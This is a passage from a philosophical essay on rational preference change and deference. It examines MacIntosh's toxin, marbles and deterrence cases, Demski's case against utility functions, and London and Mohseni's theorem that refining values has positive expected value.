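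Say the money is worth 100 to her and the sickness −10. She would most like to collect the money without drinking the poison. But she knows tonight that once she has the money, drinking will only make her sick. If she expects to act on her present preferences tomorrow, she can't seriously intend to drink, so she gets nothing. MacIntosh's solution is that she should come to prefer drinking the poison. She will then intend to drink it, collect the money and drink, which is worth 90 by her old utilities.

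Ines therefore has a reason to acquire a utility function that favours the poison. But by her present utilities, she wouldn't want that function to make tomorrow's choice, because she would lose 10 points. She gains the 100 points from having the function tonight. The inequality for practical deference excludes such gains, as it did for the AI system that came to dislike breaking promises.

The money also gives Ines no evidence about whether the poison is worth drinking. If her benefactor had asked her to want a glass of vinegar instead, she would have had the same reason to want that. MacIntosh acknowledges that this is an unusual reason for a preference. People normally prefer something because they think it is objectively valuable, because it has a feature they already like, or because it will help them get something else they want. He thinks they can also have reason to prefer it because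 the preference itself will help them get what they want.

In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (MacIntosh 1993), new utilities can even be the opposite of the old ones. You want as many marbles as possible, and someone who has plenty is tired of guarding them from you. He offers you five if you come to want exactly five. In a second version, he will give you five only if you come to hate marbles. If you refuse, you get none. MacIntosh thinks you should change your preferences in both versions, because by your present preferences five marbles are better than none. But in the second version, you would be foolish to use your new utilities for any decision about marbles, since you would then give away as many as you could.

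MacIntosh uses the example of life insurance to answer the objection that marbles you hate can't satisfy you. People reasonably want their families to have money after they die, although by then they won't want anything. A rational agent tries to bring about what she now prefers, whether or not she will still prefer it when it happens. So you can satisfy a preference by giving it up, even if you don't enjoy the result.

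He suggests that people sometimes face such choices outside philosophy. A teenager who longs for acceptance may discover that his classmates will accept him only if he stops caring what they think. The discovery gives him a reason to become more independent, but it doesn't show that independence is better than acceptance. If his classmates admired conformity, he would have a reason to become more conformist instead.

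### Wanting to retaliate

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, describes a similar problem about deterrence. The best way to prevent an attack may be to form a genuine intention to retaliate, even though retaliating might only cause more useless harm. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considers the moral side of this problem. If retaliation would be wrong, intending it seems wrong too, but the intention may prevent the harm.

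Suppose an attack on a country would do 100 units of harm, and retaliation would do another 100 without preventing anything. The country's leader wants as little harm as possible. If the enemy knows she won't retaliate, he will attack, and the harm will be 100. If he knows she will, the chance of an attack falls to 1%, and the expected harm is 0.01 × 200 = 2. MacIntosh concludes that she should come to prefer retaliation for its own sake. She adopts this new preference because it serves her old ones, and if an attack comes, she will retaliate because she will then want to.

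By her old preference, retaliating after an attack would also be a mistake. That preference favors adopting the new one only because she expects hardly ever to act on it. If we counted every effect of handing over a decision as a reason for practical deference, we would have to say that the leader defers to anyone whose known thirst for revenge would frighten the enemy. But she can want such a person in charge of the missiles and still think him completely wrong about revenge. A machine that launched them automatically would deter the enemy just as well, even if it valued nothing.

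MacIntosh's proposal competes with one by the philosopher David Gauthier, who thought that the leader could keep her preferences and adopt a disposition to retaliate. He argued that adopting the disposition is rational because it best serves her preferences, and that retaliating is rational because it expresses a rational disposition. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, objects to the same reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two people does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A disposition to cooperate may persuade the other person to cooperate. Once they have, the disposition's only remaining effect is to make you pass up a gain, so the principle that made it rational to adopt the disposition now makes it rational to drop it. If you foresee this, you can't rely on the disposition. If you make it impossible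 to drop, it will force you to cooperate without giving you a reason to.

Changing preferences is supposed to avoid this because the old preference is no longer there as a reason to drop the new one. But not every cooperative preference gives people a reason to cooperate. Suppose two people both come to rank joint cooperation first, at 40 points. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 30, joint defection 20, and cooperating with a defector 10. If they choose in secret and each thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25. Defecting is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20, which is also 25, so neither has a reason to cooperate rather than defect.

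MacIntosh therefore recommends a more complicated preference, which is to cooperate with people whose preferences are suitably like yours and to defect against everyone else, including people who would cooperate with anyone. People who always cooperate hardly seem to deserve this treatment. The preference includes it because exploiting them better satisfies your old preferences.

In a later paper on assurances and threats, MacIntosh argues that any theory that counts these intentions as irrational leads to contradictions. He thinks the only theory that avoids the contradictions is one in which agents first change their aims, so that they can then intend and act rationally.

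### Whether such changes corrupt the agent

Lewis, Kavka and Gauthier all rejected the idea that a rational agent would change her preferences in this way, according to MacIntosh. Kavka argued that because retaliation remains undesirable by the leader's original preferences, she cannot come to prefer it directly, just by seeing that the preference would be useful. She could rationally arrange for something to change her, or hand the decision to someone else, but then she would be arranging her own corruption.

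MacIntosh distinguishes three forms this corruption could take. The leader might acquire a tendency to act against her preferences, or an isolated urge to retaliate that conflicts with her other preferences. He agrees that either would make her irrational. In the third form, her preferences change together, so that after an attack she prefers retaliation all things considered. MacIntosh denies that this is corruption, as long as her beliefs still follow the evidence. She is irrational only by the standard of her old preferences, which gave her a reason to replace them.

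He has a good case that she isn't irrational afterwards, since her new preferences can satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and her old ones have no obvious authority over her once she has lost them. But her old preferences gave her a reason to acquire the new ones, not a reason to think that the options she now prefers are better. Similarly, someone who is afraid of flying can recommend taking sleeping pills for a flight without thinking that it is better in general to spend an afternoon unconscious than awake.

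MacIntosh tries to connect the two. He considers an objection that he credits to the philosopher Howard Sobel: an argument that it is useful to prefer retaliation should lead the leader only to prefer having that preference, not to prefer retaliation itself. He replies that we can argue for a claim by arguing that belief in it would be true. He grants that preferences usually work differently, since it can be useful to prefer something bad. But he thinks that in these unusual situations, showing that the preference is preferable also shows that its object is preferable.

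This step isn't convincing. The leader can have the useful preference only if she is prepared to retaliate, and the two together produce an expected harm of 2, which is better than 100. But if the attack comes, retaliating still raises the harm from 100 to 200. A package can be worth accepting even if part of it is bad, so its overall value gives us no reason to think that part is good.

MacIntosh has another reply that doesn't depend on this step. If the leader can't come to prefer retaliation directly, she may still be able to do so through conditioning, and she should if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. His 1993 paper adds hypnotherapy, pills and keeping the right or wrong company as other methods. This makes changing her preferences a sensible plan but, as with the pill that would make Ines prefer solitude, it doesn't support the new preference itself.

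If there is a correct utility function, it is especially strange that retaliation should become better because an enemy can tell what the leader wants. MacIntosh suggests that the objective values of acts might vary with their circumstances, so that retaliating could be right for someone who was obliged to acquire a preference for it. He is more confident that his argument works for people who think value depends on preferences. On their view, there may be no fact about value for the leader to get wrong, but she still hasn't learned anything about retaliation that made it look better by her original utilities.

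In a referee's report on MacIntosh's paper, Kavka asked why anyone should care about satisfying a preference that is justified only by its usefulness to an earlier one, which might itself be justified only by its usefulness to another. MacIntosh answers that having a basic preference for something already means caring about it. The chain of justification can end with a preference a person was born with, which needs no further justification. This explains how Ines could care about drinking the poison, but it doesn't give her a reason, before she changes, to think that she has been undervaluing it.

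The argument also may not apply to someone, given their preferences. If Ines cares more about keeping her present character than about a million dollars, changing won't serve her preferences. MacIntosh accepts this, but he doesn't think rationality requires her to care so much about staying the same. Someone like Thoma's agent, who wants to be steady, would need a larger prize to make changing worthwhile.

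### Whether the changed agent would change back

By her old utilities, Ines would like to collect the million dollars and then lose her taste for poison before she has to drink it. She can't plan this and still qualify for the money, because she has to intend to drink. If she has arranged to take a second pill at dawn to cure her of the taste, she knows tonight that she won't drink. In another version, from MacIntosh's 1993 paper, she gets the money for wanting tonight to drink tomorrow. The second pill might work there, and she would end up with the full 100.

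Without such an arrangement, MacIntosh thinks that she won't change back, even after she is paid. He distinguishes the reason for acquiring a preference from what the preference is for. She acquired hers to get the money, but she now wants to drink the poison for its own sake. MacIntosh says that she won't regret the change either, because she will look back on it with her new values. Similarly, the leader who acquired a preference for retaliation to prevent harm won't lose it when deterrence fails.

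By his general test, a set of preferences is rational to keep if no other set would be more likely to satisfy it. Ines's old preferences fail this test before the offer expires, because she can satisfy them better by changing them. Her new preferences pass it tomorrow, because losing her taste for the poison would make her less likely to drink it.

Under the test, an agent should sometimes change preferences again. Suppose you made yourself hate marbles to get five, and you then meet someone who will force more on you unless you come to want them. Your hatred of marbles now gives you a reason to start wanting them. MacIntosh says this doesn't mean you should have refused the first change, because you made it to serve the preferences you had then.

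The new preferences can also be too broad. Suppose the leader learns after an attack that nothing could have deterred the enemy. If she simply prefers to retaliate, she will still retaliate. MacIntosh therefore advises her to acquire a narrower preference, for retaliating only against attackers whom her readiness to retaliate might have deterred. Similarly, Ines should come to like only the nausea that someone has paid her a million dollars to intend, and keep disliking all other nausea. He considers this coherent because the two kinds of nausea have different histories and she can care about that difference.

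This advice makes sense if the aim is for Ines to do as well as possible as measured by her old utilities. She uses them to choose the new preference, limit its scope and decide whether the prize is large enough, without giving the new preference any weight. If she regarded the new preference as a better guide to value, she would have no reason to keep it so narrow.

The fact that the leader will want to keep her new preference doesn't support it either. Omohundro's book burner, whose values were altered by an arsonist, would also want to keep his new values. Unlike the book burner, the leader chose the change on the basis of her old preferences. MacIntosh thinks that this also makes her the same person afterwards. He imagines Christ acquiring the values of Dr. Strangelove to prevent an attack, and argues that he would still be Christ because his new values developed rationally from his old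 ones, which wouldn't be true if someone had rewired his brain. Even if MacIntosh is right, a person can survive a change that doesn't improve her judgement about what is worth wanting.

### Sharing the values of someone who has the facts wrong

A person can also accept someone else's valuations without wanting to delegate to them. Suppose Ines thinks she will understand what matters in life better at 80, and is willing to adopt whatever valuations she will have then. She learns that her older self will value living near her friends at 10, a house with a garden at 4, and a flat in town without friends nearby at 0, so she now assigns them the same values.

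But she also expects her memory to fail. When the time comes to choose between the house and the flat, her older self will be 90% confident that her friends still live in town. Ines knows that they plan to move away, and even after learning her older self's opinion she is only 10% confident that they will be there:

| | By her older self's credences | By Ines's credences |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in town | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
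| House with a garden | 4 | 4 |

Ines's older self would choose the flat. Letting her do so would lose Ines 3 points by the valuations they share, so Ines should buy the house now if she can.

Total Trust fails here, and delegating every decision requires it, even between people who share their utilities. If Ines learns that her older self estimates the flat at 9 or more, her own estimate is still only 1. The two agree about what matters, but her older self is wrong about where her friends live.

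We could avoid this problem by borrowing only the older self's utilities. If Ines chooses using those utilities and her own credences, she buys the house. But it is usually hard to get a person's utilities without also getting their credences, and an agent who waits for her later self to decide will get both. Ann, who expected to commit the gambler's fallacy, had the same problem.

### When the two agree

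To bring practical and theoretical deference together, we have to exclude each of these cases. Three conditions are enough:

- The agent is willing to delegate every decision, including those whose results depend on what the other person believes and values.
- She expects to gain from delegating only through the choices the other person makes.
- The assumptions described earlier for Theorem 3.4 hold, including that the other person is certain of her own credences and utilities.

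The agent doesn't need to check separately that the other person has good credences, because she wouldn't be willing to delegate every decision if they were poor. Herrmann and colleagues' theorem then guarantees that the two will agree once the agent learns the other person's credences and utilities.

The treatment for Ines's back shows how much this requires. When only the price could vary, her later self could value a suitable treatment at 0.6 without doing any harm. But if the clinic can also withdraw its offer when the treatment doesn't suit her, her later self would wrongly refuse a suitable treatment at a price of 0.8. Any value below 1 leads to the same mistake at some price between that value and 1. Any value above 1 leads her later self to pay too much at some price between 1 and that value. If the clinic can instead withdraw its offer when the treatment does suit her, the same argument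 rules out every value except −1 for an unsuitable treatment.

So if Ines would let her later self make all these decisions, her later self must value a treatment that suits her at 1 and one that doesn't at −1. When Ines learns which valuation her later self has, she will adopt it exactly. This is theoretical deference about the treatment, but it doesn't change her ultimate preferences. She always valued a suitable treatment at 1, and she has learned that this one is suitable.

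Her ultimate preferences could change if she already believed in a correct utility function, like Pettigrew's objectivist, and trusted her later self to know more about it. For instance, she might trust her later self to know better how much a healthy back is really worth compared with money.

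## Refining values when possibilities are not fully described

So far, Ines has had a utility for every world. But if Lenman is right that complete worlds are too complex for people to have preferences between them, the fixity requirement doesn't constrain real people. A defender of fixity needs a version that applies to the preferences people can have.

### Valuing propositions instead of worlds

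Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, makes such a version possible. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, an agent assigns credences and utilities to propositions, claims such as "Ines goes for a walk". Acts, circumstances and outcomes are all propositions, so Ines has credences about whether she will go for a walk as well as about whether it will rain.

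The value of a proposition is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if it is true. For propositions A and B,

V(A) = P(B | A) × V(A and B) + P(not B | A) × V(A and not B)

Suppose that if Ines goes for a walk, there is a 75% chance it stays dry and a 25% chance it rains. A dry walk is worth 8 to her and a wet one −4. Going for a walk is then worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × (−4) = 5.

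Ines can divide the parts in the same way. A dry walk might be worth 10 if she meets a friend and 6 if she doesn't. If the two are equally likely, they average 8, which is the value she gave a dry walk. Bolker's axioms assume that this can go on forever. Every proposition that could be true divides into more specific ones, so no proposition describes a world completely. The value of each proposition has to be consistent with the values of its parts, but Ines doesn't need to work out those values first.

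London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, summarise Bolker's result that if an agent's preferences between propositions satisfy four conditions, some assignment of credences and utilities represents them. One condition, averaging, requires that when A and B can't both be true, "A or B" never ranks above the better of them or below the worse.

We can now restate the fixity requirement without mentioning worlds. When Ines learns E and nothing else, the value of any proposition A should become the value that "A and E" already had:

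V(A after learning E) = V(A and E before)

If she learns that it will rain, going for a walk should become worth −4, since that is the value she already gave to walking in the rain. But if she starts to distinguish two kinds of walk, this rule doesn't determine what either is worth, because she had no earlier value for them.

### Whether preferences need worlds beneath them

Abram Demski's forum post *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) argues that a rational agent can do without a utility function over worlds. The post criticizes a view Demski calls reductive utility, which assumes that worlds are basically physical configurations of the universe, that preferences come from a function that assigns each world a number, and that a computer could calculate that function to any desired precision.

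On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and Ines cares about friendship, her utility function must detect friendship in an arrangement of quarks. Demski prefers to start with what an agent can think about. Ines infers both tables and quarks from her experience, so she can value either directly. A world would be a proposition that describes everything, and there may be no such proposition, because she could always add another detail.

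In his main example, an agent gets 10 for pushing a button on any day she likes, and −10 if she never pushes it. To calculate the utility of a whole history, a program would look for the day on which she pushes the button. If she never does, the program searches forever, because no finite stretch of the history shows that she won't push it later. The third assumption therefore excludes these preferences.

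An agent who values propositions only needs a credence that she will ever push the button. Say she gives 0.4 to pushing it on the first day, 0.4 to the second and 0.2 to never. Her prospects are worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. If the first day passes without a push, her credence in never pushing it rises to 1/3, and her prospects fall to about 3.3. She has updated the value without examining an infinite history. (Since pushing the button now is worth 10, she would in fact push it immediately.)

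Demski would ultimately go further and use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to claims, including unproved mathematical ones. The agent would have no underlying utility function and could update her estimates of value in any way that doesn't make her too easy to exploit. He admits that such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while always believing that she would eventually press it.

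In the comments, one reviewer accepted that preferences don't have to be about particles, but thought the framework only hinted at a solution because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how their values respond to observations. The reviewer also doubted that we need uncomputable utility functions, and pointed out that valuing propositions doesn't always avoid uncomputability. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts at step n. A computer can easily calculate what happens on each day for any given program, but it can't calculate the probability that the button ever goes down.

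Other commenters defended utility functions more directly. One said that deciding did feel like imagining outcomes and weighing how likely and how good each would be. Another said that the function could apply to a simple model of the world, with only as much detail as the agent cares about. Demski replied that people can always add a new fact to such a model. He also conceded that his post only described a plausible alternative to one particular view and didn't make a strong case against utility functions in general.

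A defender of fixity can accept much of this, because fixity doesn't require worlds to be physical or utilities to be computable. The defender can also reconstruct worlds from propositions, by treating each complete and consistent choice of which propositions are true as a world. Demski agrees that one can define worlds this way. He says he has heard that one can also recover a utility function on them, but he hasn't found the construction and doubts that an agent could generally compute it. So there may be a fixed function behind Ines's preferences, but she may be unable to use it to evaluate a possibility that is new to her.

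### Dividing an option into parts

Suppose Ines's friends invite her to share a house with them. She values moving in at 5 and keeping her flat at 6. She hasn't yet thought about how the household would eat. They might all eat together every evening, or everyone might cook for themselves, and she considers these equally likely. After some thought, she values a house with shared meals at 8 and one with separate meals at 2. These average 5, so her value for moving in stays the same.

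What she gains from drawing this distinction depends on what she can do with it:

| After drawing the distinction | What she does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| She can't influence the meals or find out about them | keeps her flat | 6 |
| She can find out about the meals before she answers | moves in if meals are shared, otherwise keeps her flat | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 |
| She can choose how the household eats | moves in and chooses shared meals | 8 |

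Before she drew the distinction, her best option was worth 6. In the middle row, refining her values raises this to 7. This resembles Good's theorem on free information, since she benefits from learning a fact about the house, but she had to notice that meals mattered to her before she would have known to ask about them.

London and Mohseni's model corresponds to the bottom row. An agent uses a proposition she hadn't considered to divide one of her acts into two more specific acts that she can choose between. She may also revise her credences. For instance, once Ines has pictured the shared meals, she may think it more likely that she will move in.

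Before refining, the agent doesn't know what distinction she will draw, but she is supposed to have probabilities for how the values and credences of the parts will turn out. Let u₁ and u₂ be the two values and q the later credence that the first part holds if the whole does. The paper's central assumption, the Refinement Reflection Principle, is that her present value for the act equals the average she expects to give it after refinement:

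U(A now) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

Ines satisfies this if she is certain that the parts will be worth 8 and 2 at even odds. She also satisfies it if she thinks the parts are equally likely to be worth 8 and 6 (an average of 7) or 4 and 2 (an average of 3).

London and Mohseni then prove (Theorem 4) that refinement has strictly positive expected value, so that

E[value of the best act after refining] > value of the best act now

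The theorem requires the following:

- The act she refines is already a best act by her present utilities.
- After refining it, she can choose either part.
- Both parts have positive probability, and she is certain that refining won't show the original act to be impossible or inevitable.
- She thinks the parts may differ in value.
- Her expectations satisfy the Refinement Reflection Principle.
- Refining costs nothing.

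The proof starts from the fact that, whatever the two parts turn out to be worth, the better one is worth at least as much as any average of them, and more if they differ. So the expected value of the better part is higher than the expected average. By the reflection principle, that expected average is the original act's current value, which is also the current value of the best act, since the original act was a best one. After refining, the agent can take the better part or something better still.

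The theorem doesn't cover Ines's choice as described, because moving in is worth less to her than keeping the flat. If the flat were worth only 4, moving in would be her best act, and refining it would raise the value of her best option from 5 to 8. Refining an inferior option can't hurt her if her other options keep their values and refining has no drawbacks of its own, but it may not help. For example, if the parts of moving in turned out to be worth 5.5 and 4.5, she would still keep the flat, which is worth 6.

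The assumption that she can choose either part is more demanding. Being able to distinguish the parts doesn't mean being able to choose between them. Ines's friends may already have decided how they will eat, in which case she is in one of the first two rows of the table.

The model can also cover entirely new acts if we treat them as parts of the act "do something I haven't thought of". But to apply the reflection principle, Ines must already assign a value to that act, and it is hard to see what she would base that value on.

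Refinement avoids the earlier argument that an agent can't gain by deciding with a known utility function v instead of her own function u. That argument assumed that u assigned a utility to every option, so she could already have picked whatever she would choose using v. Ines couldn't have picked a house with shared meals, because she hadn't distinguished it from any other house. Her refined utilities can match her old ones on every choice that the old ones could settle.

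If each refinement loses her some utility, she should continue as long as the next one is expected to gain at least as much as it loses. Suppose successive distinctions would gain 3, 1 and 0.4, and drawing each one loses 0.5. She should draw two, for a net gain of 3. London and Mohseni prove that this rule is optimal when the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero. They describe rational choice as having two stages, refining and then maximising, and they find it paradoxical that someone who simply maximises her current utility function does worse than someone who refines it first. But refining is itself a choice, and she can estimate its value in advance, so if she refines because the expected gain exceeds the loss, she is already maximising.

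### Dilemmas, games and bargaining

Refinement can also help people who don't know how to weigh their values against each other. Suppose a friend shows Ines his dreadful novel. Honesty favours telling him what she thinks, and compassion favours keeping quiet. If she divides the option of telling him into telling him bluntly and helping him improve the book, she may find that helping him is both more honest and kinder than silence. She can then decide without knowing how to trade honesty against compassion. London and Mohseni prove that refinement resolves such a dilemma with positive probability if the outcomes the person considers possible include a suitable range in which it does. This condition is close to assuming the conclusion, but the theorem shows that weighing the values against each other isn't always necessary.

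They also apply the model to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If one player divides an act into two, both players may prefer the same version of it, and the total payoff in the best equilibrium is then expected to rise above zero. They exclude games like chess, where the rules guarantee that one player's gain is always the other's loss. They state the theorem for all cases where the changes to the two players' payoffs aren't perfectly opposed, but their proof assumes more, including that the changes don't tend to go in opposite directions.

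In their bargaining example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange. Each wants as much of it as possible until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. If each cares about nothing else, both can get everything they want instead of half. More generally, London and Mohseni argue that both parties to a symmetric bargain can expect to gain from drawing such a distinction if their priorities may differ. Their argument uses John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal.

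Their proof relies on the claim that adding new possible bargains never makes either party worse off under Nash's solution, but this isn't true in general. Suppose the best the two can do is 0.75 each, and a new bargain would give one of them 1 and the other 0.7. The product of their utilities rises from 0.5625 to 0.7, so Nash's solution selects the new bargain and the other party loses. If neither knows in advance who would lose, both may still expect to gain, but showing this would take a different argument.

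### Discovering values or changing them

In the original example, refining doesn't change any of Ines's existing preferences. She values moving into the house at 8 if meals are shared and 2 if they are separate, which averages 5, so she still prefers the flat if she knows nothing more about the house. She has only acquired preferences about possibilities she hadn't distinguished before. A defender of fixity who lets people fill gaps in their values can accept this.

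But the reflection principle permits more than filling gaps, because it requires Ines's present value to match her refined one only on average across the ways refinement might turn out. Suppose she thinks about the meals and ends up valuing the parts at 8 and 6. Moving in is now worth 7 to her, and she prefers it to the flat even if she can't choose or find out how the household eats. She preferred the flat before, and she has learned nothing about the house or her friends since.

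The defender can say that by thinking about the meals, the agent discovered what moving in had been worth to her all along. On this view, her 5 was only a quick estimate, like a guess at a long sum before adding it up.

London and Mohseni's description of their model partly supports this. They begin with an ideal agent who has evaluated every possible refinement, and define an ordinary agent's utilities as the ideal ones restricted to the propositions she has considered. They also say that the changes they study come from specifying the agent's existing commitments more precisely, and distinguish these changes from transformative experiences. But if Ines's utilities were the ideal ones with some propositions left out, moving in would already have its ideal value of 5, and refinement could never change it to 7. The model allows such changes, so her present value must be an estimate. Elsewhere,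 London and Mohseni say that inquiry "can alter values themselves", which goes beyond discovering them.

Ammann distinguishes discovery from change by asking whether the result depends on how the person got there, and this test applies here too. Suppose that Ines, thinking carefully and making no factual mistakes, would value shared meals at 8 after a cheerful supper with her friends but at 4 after a week of noisy neighbours. If further thought wouldn't lead her to the same figure in both cases, her earlier outlook didn't determine what shared meals were worth.

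A similar disagreement arose in the comments on Demski's post. Demski suggested that people may never finish reconciling their different ways of seeing the world, such as an economist's and a hippie's, so there may be no final utility function to reach. The reviewer preferred to say that people's preferences change over time, and that how they change is a fact about people that we shouldn't expect to derive from principles of rationality.

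The probabilities in London and Mohseni's model could express Ines's uncertainty about what she already values or about what she will come to value. The equations are the same, but the gain means something different in each case. If she is discovering her values, her refined utilities are a better measure of what she cares about now, so choosing by them is an improvement by her present standards. Someone who believes in a correct utility function could similarly treat refinement as evidence about it. If refinement instead gives her new values, the theorem shows only that she can expect to do better by the values she ends up with.

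### What the reflection principle excludes

The proof of Theorem 4 doesn't need the full reflection principle, only that the act's present value is lower than the expected value of its better part. Suppose the flat is worth 4 to Ines, and she expects the two kinds of house to turn out to be worth 8 and 2. If she carelessly valued moving in at 7 instead of the 5 the principle requires, refining would still raise the value of her best act from 7 to 8. If she valued moving in at 9, refining would lower it from 9 to 8.

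The comparison would mean very little, though, without some link between the old values and the new. A drug that added 10 to the value of everything would raise the value of Ines's best act by 10 without changing any of her preferences. The reflection principle excludes this, because she would expect every act to be worth more to her after taking the drug than it is now.

London and Mohseni's principle excludes any other change whose direction an agent can predict, unless she already values things accordingly. If she is considering a retreat that nearly always makes people value solitude more, she can't count its effect on her as refinement while continuing to value solitude as she does now. The same goes for a salesman whose visits reliably make people want what he sells. London and Mohseni compare their principle with Steele and Stefánsson's principle for people who become aware of new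 possibilities, under which a rational agent shouldn't expect her preference rankings to change.

The principle also excludes some changes that seem reasonable. One of Callard's aspirants takes a music appreciation class, hoping to value classical music more than she does now. If she expects to succeed, the principle requires her to value the music that much already, but she enrolled because she can't yet hear what is so good about it.

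However, the principle permits a conversion that Ines considers unlikely. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will come to value moving in at 14 and a 90% chance that she will value it at 4, the average is still 5. She may then come back from a weekend with her friends enthusiastic about communal living, and the principle does not distinguish this change from one produced by careful reflection.

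The principle also permits manipulation in a random direction. Suppose a hypnotist will toss a coin and make Ines value moving in at 8 if it lands heads and at 2 if it lands tails. Her expected later value is 5, as the principle requires. If she then chooses between the house and the flat, which is still worth 6 to her, she can expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 by the utilities she will have, the same figures as in the middle row of the table. But by her present utilities, she has an even chance of moving into a house worth 5 or keeping a flat worth 6, for an average of 5.5. She would do better to avoid the hypnotist and keep her flat.

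To exclude him, we need a condition on each possible outcome as well as on the average. When Ines supposes that she will come to give moving in a value of 8, she should already value it at 8 under that supposition. This makes sense if she will reach that figure by talking the idea over with her friends and noticing how much she would enjoy the suppers, but not if the figure depends on a coin toss.
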